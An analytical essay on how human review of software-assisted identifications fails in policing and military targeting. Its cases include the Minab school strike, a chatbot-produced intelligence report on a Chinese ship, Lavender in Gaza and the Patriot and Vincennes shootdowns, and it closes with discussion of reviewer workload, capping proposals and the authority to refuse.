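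An officer can catch almost all misread plates in a few seconds by looking at the car. Human approval should work very well here because someone who checks a misread plate will see the error, whereas they might mistake a look-alike face for the right one. It failed in San Francisco because no one checked the plate before drawing a gun.

Police can also check a face match against plate-reader records, which do not depend on what a car's owner looks like. In the Dillon case, the officer asked for a search covering the day of the incident and the days on either side. According to the complaint, no reader in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles. This does not prove that he was elsewhere, because the cameras do not cover every road and he could have travelled in another car. Suppose the readers would have had a 60% chance of recording him if he had been the culprit. Finding nothing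 then multiplies the odds that he was the culprit by about 0.4. Odds of 1 to 5 after the match and the line-up would fall to 1 to 12.5, lower than before the line-up. The complaint alleges that the officer left the result out of the warrant application, so the judge could not take it into account.

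## Three military identifications that passed human review

Police who check a stolen-car alert against the same out-of-date record that caused it learn nothing new. Armed forces can make this mistake on a larger scale, because analysts, lawyers and commanders may all rely on one entry in an intelligence database. That appears to be why the United States struck a school in Iran in February 2026. That spring, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. In Syria in 2019, software reportedly detected a vehicle near a raid, and helicopters then attacked it.

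The US military has confirmed few of the facts in these cases. Most of the detail comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of them may have wanted to protect their own department or employer.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in the country's south. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Two Bloomberg investigations give the fullest account of how the school became a target. The Los Angeles Times published versions of them as *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) in June and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) in September.

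Counts of the dead differ. ProPublica cites Iranian health officials, while Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives figures from Iranian state media and Amnesty International. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's count, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the count from a United Nations fact-finding mission.

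| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian health officials | More than 165 | Most were under 12 |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and one teacher's unborn child. In March an Iranian-American journalist, Banafsheh Zand, objected that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed any figure. Amnesty and the UN mission have since published almost the same total as the prosecutor, though they may have relied partly on Iranian records. Bloomberg reported a total of nearly 200 in June and a lower one in September.

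American officials have said little on the record. Pete Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, would lead a formal investigation, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported. Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

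Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given a cause, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic. Public knowledge of the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials and commercially available satellite images.

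### A record that nobody corrected

American intelligence had long classified the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's armed forces. The classification may once have been right. Straight Arrow News reports that the school and the base shared a compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

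In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, people familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg. The tool was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database from which the military builds its target lists. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

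The June Los Angeles Times article also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff were using images last updated seven years earlier. If so, their latest image dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground had already been there for at least a year, so the age of the images cannot fully explain the mistake. Someone who already believes that a site is a naval base may assume that the football pitch is for the sailors, and may miss the significance of a new wall without an earlier image for comparison.

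MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on staff entering information by hand. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies". A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there.

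The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative record, according to the same article, and the database holds the no-strike lists as well as the target lists. This weakens the no-strike lists as an independent check, because a planner who consults them to find out whether a target is a school is using the same database that describes it as a naval facility.

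### The reviews before the strike

The White House wanted an overwhelming first assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Centcom staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old military classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The proposal then went through the usual reviews, which have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's account, reports that confidence in the classification stayed high throughout.

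According to these accounts, people rather than the software had identified the building years earlier, and Maven passed on their identification with a recommendation to strike it on the first day. When a target appears on a current screen with a current priority, the record behind it can look much more recent than it is.

Extra reviewers catch more errors only if their mistakes are independent, as with two people comparing the same faces. Reviewers who read the same record and consulted nothing else could all have made the same mistake.

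A review by Centcom's civilian-harm team might have brought in other information, because the team's job includes mapping where civilians live and work around a target. Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had cut this team from ten people to one, and similar teams across the department by about 90%. Nobody from the team looked at the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because officials had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years, but no rule required them, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about Minab. According to Straight Arrow News, officials later refilled a few of the posts.

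Target vetting was another chance to catch the error. It is optional under joint doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to omit it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it is unclear whether Centcom started the formal vetting process. Vetters consider new imagery and disagreements about what a target is. A recent image would have been more useful to them than the analyst's 2019 remark, which they would have missed if they had looked for disagreements only in the official database.

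CNN reported in July that commanders had a warning. According to Straight Arrow News, the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some of the Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, but three sources said senior commanders approved some of those strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

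This is hard to reconcile with an account in which nothing prompted anyone to doubt the target. Both could be true if the flag gave only the record's age, because a commander might reasonably think that naval bases seldom turn into schools. But if CNN's sources are right, the approval step failed more seriously than the other accounts suggest, because somebody had a reason to check the record and went ahead without checking it.

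### The dispute over the AI's role

Soon after the strike, critics of military AI suspected that software had chosen the school. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts instead. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

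The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation to Bloomberg in September agreed that the data were old, but they also blamed an over-reliance on AI. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. In a talk about Maven on 12 March, two weeks after the strike, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described other functions, such as combining data and planning attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

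Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for what goes into Maven, but added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies.

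These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People made the error and left it in the database. Later, if Bloomberg's officials are right, other people did not check for it because they thought the software already did. This was an error of omission, in which staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. If Palantir's denial is correct, the staff's reliance looks worse, because Maven did not check for stale records and the lack of a warning was therefore no evidence that this one was sound.

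Nobody has produced evidence that an AI system made the decision. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, holds the command responsible and says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it in 2017.

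The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything it could to check what the building was. It found that this failure "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. Just Security, which attributes the classification to the Defense Intelligence Agency, argues that a factually wrong classification cannot make a building a lawful target, however confident people were in it. That argument settles the building's status, but whether a particular commander was at fault also depends on what that person knew and could have checked, so the disputed warnings about outdated records may matter a great deal.

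### What changed after Minab

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. Centcom has also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. Outsiders can't calculate the checks' catch rate without knowing how many errors they missed.

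The new checks add an independent source only if the software uses information that does not come from the old record. If it rereads the target folder, it can detect entries that contradict each other, but a consistent record can still be wrong. A new satellite image or a business listing is an independent source that can contradict the record. The software can help by looking for such a source for every target, which hurried staff may not do.

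Public listings may be out of date, and an enemy could register an ammunition store as a school. The software's reading of an image may also be less independent than the image itself. If staff tell it that a site is a naval base and ask it to find problems, it may still interpret an ambiguous building as part of the base.

Maven also cannot correct the official database, MIDB, by itself. If it flags a school and staff drop the target, somebody still has to change the MIDB entry, or the next target list may include the building again. Similarly, the analyst's 2019 remark about the change had no effect because nobody transferred it to the record that everyone else used.

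Better software checks could also make people check less, as the experiments with very reliable aids suggest. In February, staff who assumed that Maven would find stale records were apparently mistaken. The new checks make that assumption more reasonable and so more tempting, but reviewers will now see a clean result attached to any wrong record the software misses.

### The Chinese ship

The wrong belief at Minab was years old, but a new one can spread quickly through a military organisation. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated that spring claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Their CNN story relied on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board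 China ship*, 2026). The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, so the incident has not been officially confirmed.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the most detailed account of the sequence. The Hawaii headquarters of US special operations forces in the Pacific supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered the intelligence into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

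The origin of the claim became harder to see at each step. A manifest lists goods by name, and many goods have both civilian and nuclear uses, so even an accurate manifest may not show their purpose. The chatbot's answer mixed what the sources contained with what it had inferred from them. The analyst could still have separated the two by checking the manifest and the intercepts. The finished report came in a format its recipients were used to trusting, and they probably could not separate the two, since officials discovered only later that a chatbot had produced it.

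It is unclear whether the chatbot expressed any doubt, but its conclusion was an inference that nobody had verified, and that alone should have made the reader cautious. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainties, and distinguish the underlying information from their own judgements. Software that reproduces the headings and tone of a standard report can make it look as though an analyst has done this work. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports intelligence experts' view that the government has no single set of standards for verifying information from AI tools.

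Something similar happened to Kimberlee Williams. One county police force knew that her name came from face recognition, but the next heard only that somebody had "recognized" her. In both cases, nothing prompted the receiving officials to ask about the software, because the account they received no longer mentioned it. A report that printed the manifest entry beside the chatbot's conclusion would have let any reader compare the two.

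Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot check how wrong the report was.

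Summaries of the story differ slightly on what stopped the operation. The Straits Times, in an AFP report, says that officials called it off after determining that the chatbot had misidentified the material. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the turning point as the discovery that AI had generated the claim. The difference matters for designing a check because a claim generated by a chatbot may still be true. A chatbot's involvement is a good reason to verify a claim, but an organisation that rejected every AI-assisted report would lose correct warnings along with false ones.

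Either way, the late check seems to have worked by tracing the claim to its source. As far as is known, nobody had to photograph the cargo or board the ship, so officials could probably have done the check before they sent up any aircraft. They still had time to check later because a boarding takes a while to prepare and commanders can cancel it until the last moment.

The case is evidence that people can stop a wrong identification after officials have begun to act on it. It is weaker evidence that the procedure as a whole works, because the report had already passed the analyst and then the officials who began planning a boarding based on it. It is not publicly known what made somebody look again, or whether any rule required it.

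### The vehicle at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer called Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars article mainly about Somalia, retells this account, which Barakat gave to the American broadcaster NPR.

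Most American surveillance that night was focused on the compound. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, on which Shabibi relies, Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

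It is therefore disputed whether there was a wrong identification. If the men in the vehicle were a threat, the software's detection and the commander's judgement were both correct. If Barakat's account is true, the detection was still correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. Shabibi calls the strike an "AI-powered attack", but this goes further than his evidence. Maven reportedly found the vehicle, and a person decided it was hostile.

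Detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside or what they intend. A vehicle near a raid on the leader of Islamic State is more suspicious than one on an ordinary night, but its driver could still be a villager going home. To tell villagers from fighters, the commander needed to know where the vehicle had come from, whether it was heading for the American troops, whether anyone in it was armed, and how the driver responded to any warning.

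Video from earlier in the evening could have answered some of this, for example by showing the men leaving the olive press. But people were not watching that part of the village, which is why the software was useful that night and also why there may have been little earlier video of the vehicle. When software flags things that people were not watching, its detections will tend to come with very little history, and they need more investigation than a vehicle that a drone crew has followed for an hour.

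A detection can also affect how a person interprets what comes next. In the experiment with 28 soldiers, an aid that only highlighted human figures changed how readily the soldiers called those figures hostile. The commander at Barisha, with troops on the ground and a vehicle that nobody had been tracking, may have been influenced in a similar way, though there is no public evidence of what he was thinking. Requiring him to confirm only that the software had correctly detected a vehicle would not have helped, because he could have done so and still been wrong about the men inside.

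### Where each belief could have been checked

The last row of this table assumes that Barakat's account is correct, which the US military disputes.

| Case | Wrong belief | Where it entered | Who could have caught it | What would have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab school | The building was a naval facility | An old classification that nobody updated in the official database | Staff who reviewed the building after the changes, vetters, the civilian-harm team, or commanders who knew that the record was out of date | The 2018 satellite image, the analyst's 2019 remark, or an Iranian business listing |
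| Chinese ship | The cargo included components for nuclear weapons | A chatbot's answer to an analyst's query | The analyst, the readers of the report, or the officers planning the boarding | The original manifest reporting and intercepts, read separately from the chatbot's conclusion |
| Barisha vehicle | The men in the vehicle were a threat | The step from detecting a vehicle to treating it as hostile | The ground commander, or staff watching the aircraft's video | The vehicle's earlier route, the absence of weapons, or the driver's response to a warning |

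## Time, volume and the authority to refuse

In each of these cases, somebody could have found the mistake by checking another source. Checking takes time, and US planners had more than 1,000 targets to approve for the day of the Minab strike. An approval step that works for ten proposals a week can fail at a thousand a week, even if the rules, software and reviewers stay the same.

### What a real check takes

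Suppose software proposes 1,000 buildings and people as targets, and ten reviewers have three 12-hour days to examine them. They have 360 hours between them, or 21.6 minutes per proposal. If every proposal needs two reviewers, each reviewer has 10.8 minutes for it. These figures assume that the reviewers take no breaks and do no other work.

The table shows what a real check might involve. The times are invented.

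| Step | For a building | For a person | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the claim | Find out who classified it, when and from what | Find out which data produced the score | 10 |
| Check that it is current | Compare the newest image with older ones | Confirm that he still uses the phone and lives at the address | 30 |
| Find independent evidence | Look for a listing or report that does not come from the same record | Look for a source that does not rely on the same phone data | 60 |
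| Consider alternatives | Ask what else would look like this from above | Ask whether a relative, a namesake or a civilian official would fit | 15 |
| Write down the reasons | | | 5 |

The ten reviewers could examine 180 of the 1,000 proposals if they spent two hours on each. Examining all 1,000 at that pace would take 56 reviewers, or 112 if two people checked each proposal. If the ten reviewers had to cover them all, they would have 21.6 minutes per proposal, enough to trace the claim and start comparing images. Requiring two reviewers per proposal would cut that to 10.8 minutes each, barely enough to trace the claim. An organisation that requires a second reviewer without adding staff may therefore leave both reviewers with time only to read the same record.

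A team also needs more reviewers than the average day requires, because proposals arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time from a proposal's arrival to the end of its review is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If a team can examine 50 proposals a day, this average is a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours, when it receives 40 a day, and a whole day when it receives 49. If it receives 51, the backlog keeps growing until the organisation adds staff, drops proposals or shortens the check. Shortening the check is the easiest option, and outsiders may not notice because the written procedure stays the same.

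Software can increase the number of proposals much faster than an organisation can train reviewers. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that "the machine" produced 100 in one day in May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that this compares rates of production, not strikes. A single day is also a poor guide to a yearly rate. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites press reports that the system identified around 200 targets during the whole 11-day conflict that month.

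Leaders may also demand more targets than a careful process can supply. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical article, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the Gaza war. When the chief of staff reported that 1,500 targets had been struck, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

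### Three accounts of Lavender

Lavender is a program that the Israeli military has used to score how likely a person in Gaza is to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Sources told The Washington Post, for an investigation published in December 2024, that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address and phone number could raise a person's score. Civilians who have fled their homes also change addresses and phone numbers.

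*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) is the best-known account of how people reviewed the Lavender system's output. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They said that the system marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person, only to check that the target was male, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". The army allowed this although it knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

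The 10% error rate is an internal estimate that no outsider has audited. Abraham reports that staff checked a random sample of several hundred people by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas, and that the army then approved wide use of the lists. Commanders could tell from the sample roughly how many identifications were wrong, but not which ones. If the rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were listed by mistake. Checking that a target is male cannot catch any of the men listed by mistake.

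The Israeli military denies that human review was a formality. It said in June 2024 that analysts had to investigate each suggestion independently and obtain an authorised officer's approval. It repeated its denial in 2026 in response to *NAZA*, a documentary co-directed by Abraham in which 24 Israeli military personnel speak anonymously. JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians* quotes the military as saying that Lavender "is not a database of targets approved to strike".

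In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a military source describes five stages: intelligence work, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and reassessment if new information comes in. The source says the film's witnesses typically describe only the first. If that is right, the 20 seconds covers one stage, and a lawyer or commander could still have stopped a strike on a man Lavender had wrongly marked.

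How likely they were to do so depends on what they could see. Former officials told the Post that senior commanders were not informed whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A commander who reads that a man belongs to Hamas, without knowing that the main evidence is a score, has little reason to ask for more evidence. The military does not appear to have published how many Lavender-based proposals the later stages rejected, which would be the best evidence for its account.

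The two sides also disagree about the film's sourcing. The Guardian, which produced it, says its team interviewed more than 100 sources, including senior commanders directly involved in authorising strikes (Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*). The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the 24 people on screen talk about different subjects, so their number does not corroborate any one claim. It also objects that the filmmakers did not ask the military for a response before release.

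Kahn and colleagues give a different explanation in their study of West Point cadets. They think that the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. On this view, an officer who approved quickly was applying the rules of engagement rather than deferring to a machine out of bias.

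The Post investigation supports the view that commanders lowered the standard. Before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for a target, and a senior officer and a lawyer had to validate it. The military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. Vetting a target from Lavender or Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours.

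But the Post's report does not contradict the 20-second figure. One of its sources also said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says targeting procedures there appear to vary between sectors and commanders, so officers in different units may have been describing different practices. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) likewise found the press and military accounts partly compatible. In both, the software examined the data first, but they differed on what analysts did next.

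Volume alone probably doesn't explain why the checks were so short, either. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each target did "dozens of them every day", according to the fuller quotation in TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*. Fifty such checks take 17 minutes, so unless other duties filled the rest of the day, this officer could have spent much longer on each. Reviewing everyone on the list would have been slow, though the army did not have to attack them all. A hundred reviewers working 12 hours a day would need about two months to spend two hours on each of 37,000 people, which fits the view of an Israeli intelligence source, quoted in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

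Most likely, then, commanders decided how much evidence an identification needed, and quick approvals followed from that decision. Teaching reviewers about automation bias would not have changed much, because they would still have been allowed, or expected, to approve a target on a score alone.

The Post also describes an extra check in which soldiers obtained photographs of people in their homes and used face recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but they did not show whether these people were still active in the group, and some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed this.

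### What the figures on speed and staffing leave out

Published claims about Maven concern speed and staffing. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000. The comparison comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024).

These figures do not show how many targets were correctly identified or how many wrong proposals the 20 people rejected. Much of the saving probably came from clerical tasks such as copying coordinates between systems, and cutting those is no concern. But if the number of targets is the same, each one now gets a hundredth as much staff time, and the figures do not separate clerical work from checking.

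At 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the widely cited pace of the Iran war, there are about 86 seconds for each decision, according to an article in War on the Rocks. That figure assumes one commander personally decides every strike and works all 24 hours. A hundred reviewers working 12 hours each would have 72 minutes per target, and planners can review fixed targets weeks in advance. Time is shortest for people whose work is hard to share, such as the commander and the senior lawyer.

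American planners want to go faster still. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an advocacy article, reports an aim of 1,000 strikes in one hour. Probasco describes the corps' goal more carefully, as 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If each decision took one person two hours, the corps would need 2,000 people working at once to keep that pace, about as many as Maven was supposed to make unnecessary.

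### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

A shootdown in March 2003 shows how people fail when they have only minutes to decide. A US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed it was heading for them.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry in 2004. It found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats rather than those they were likely to meet in Iraq, and it did not teach them to recognise false alarms. The software used very broad criteria to classify an object as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably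 not working, and the battery lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited the crew's picture of the airspace. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The following month, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Even a tiny error rate was therefore likely to produce wrong alerts, as it is when a camera watches a crowd in which almost nobody is wanted.

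Kahn and colleagues add in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in a semi-automatic mode that required human approval, and the soldiers who approved the engagements had learned to agree with the system.

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the climbing airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter while the ship was fighting Iranian boats. The ship's AEGIS combat system had recorded the aircraft's movements correctly. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of a civilian airliner.

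The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a slightly different account. AEGIS correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a code of a kind civil airliners use, but it did not label the aircraft an airliner, and military aircraft can use such codes too. A sailor also reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport the airliner had just left. Crew members then reported that the airliner was descending and speeding up. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious distortion of the data to fit what people expected. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

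The crew misread correct data, partly because the ship's large displays did not show altitude and somebody had to read it from a small screen and call it out. They do not seem to have weighed the software's answer and rejected it, so the case is better evidence about stress and display design than about distrust of algorithms.

The two failures need different remedies. The Patriot crew needed more freedom and more reason to doubt the system. The crew of the Vincennes already had enough freedom, but needed somebody to reread the altitude before the captain decided.

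### Capping the number of proposals

The simplest remedy is to limit how many proposals a reviewer may handle in a shift. US federal regulations already set such a limit for technicians who screen slides for cancer cells. A technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which leaves about five minutes for each slide.

Evidence from medicine suggests that rushing causes errors. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Evgeniya Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read some scans at their normal speed and others twice as fast. The radiologists made major misses in six of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. This was a small pilot study, and nobody appears to have published a similar one on military targets or police face searches.

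A cap has a drawback, as the earlier budget shows. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong and that reviewers never reject a correct one. Suppose also that a 21.6-minute check catches 30% of the errors and a two-hour check catches 70%.

| Arrangement | Proposals examined | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers examine everything quickly | 1,000 | 900 | 70 |
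| Ten reviewers examine 180 properly | 180 | 162 | 5 |

The cap prevents about 65 wrong approvals, but 738 correct proposals are still waiting after three days. A commander who believes those targets are dangerous will want to lift the cap. It will therefore probably stay in place only if someone else sets it and the organisation either hires more reviewers or configures the software to make fewer proposals.

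### Slower gates for harder cases

Reviewers can also spend more time on hard cases than on simple ones. If the ten reviewers spend ten minutes on each of 900 simple cases, they use 150 hours and have 126 minutes for each of the other 100. But it is difficult to tell which cases are hard. Sorting them by the software's confidence would put its high-confidence errors in the quick queue. At Minab, confidence in the old classification stayed high, so the school would probably have been in that queue too.

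Sorting is safer when it uses factors that do not depend on the proposed identification being right, such as the age of the evidence, the number of independent sources, and whether anybody can undo the action. Police can apologise after a stop, and commanders can call off the boarding of a ship, but nobody can reverse an air strike. Any proposal to strike a building would then go to the slow queue if it relied on one old source, however confident the wording of the record.

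Armies already vary the level of review, usually according to expected civilian harm. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) reports the Israeli military's explanation that the number of civilians at risk determined how senior the approving officer had to be. It also describes an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters even if up to 20 civilians might be killed. The military denies that any such number led to automatic approval.

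A rule of this kind does little to catch wrong identifications. If the software wrongly marks a man who lives alone, the expected civilian harm is close to zero, so the case goes to a junior officer, even though the man is a civilian.

Shereshevsky discusses a stricter version, which he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The law could presume that a strike assisted by a decision support system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit, or could permit such strikes only against high-value targets. Their main concern is that software can increase destruction even if every identification is correct. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies used to leave many alone because they could not find or process them all. Software removes that practical limit. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument is theoretical and that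 armies might have struck just as widely without the software. Restricting AI-assisted strikes to high-value targets would also give reviewers fewer proposals and more time for each.

### The right to refuse

A reviewer with the formal authority to refuse a proposal may still find it unwise to do so. Refusing takes longer than approving, since it usually requires an explanation, and it may annoy a superior who is waiting for targets. Careful reviewers also look slow if the organisation counts approvals per shift.

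Two hospital experiments suggest that working conditions strongly affect whether people refuse an order. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977), Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson used a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The studies were small, and attitudes to doctors may also have changed in the decade between them. Still, a reviewer who understands what the software gets wrong and can consult a colleague is probably more likely to refuse than one who only has permission to refuse.

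Israel's signals intelligence unit, by contrast, seems to have made it harder for analysts to raise concerns. Former senior officers told the Post that its growing emphasis on technology had weakened a "culture of warning" in which even junior analysts could take concerns straight to top commanders. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October, an experienced analyst who had found the attackers' plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time.

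Refusal can also carry a personal risk. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes how the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided in 1983 not to report an apparent American missile launch because he correctly believed the warning computer was wrong. Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log.

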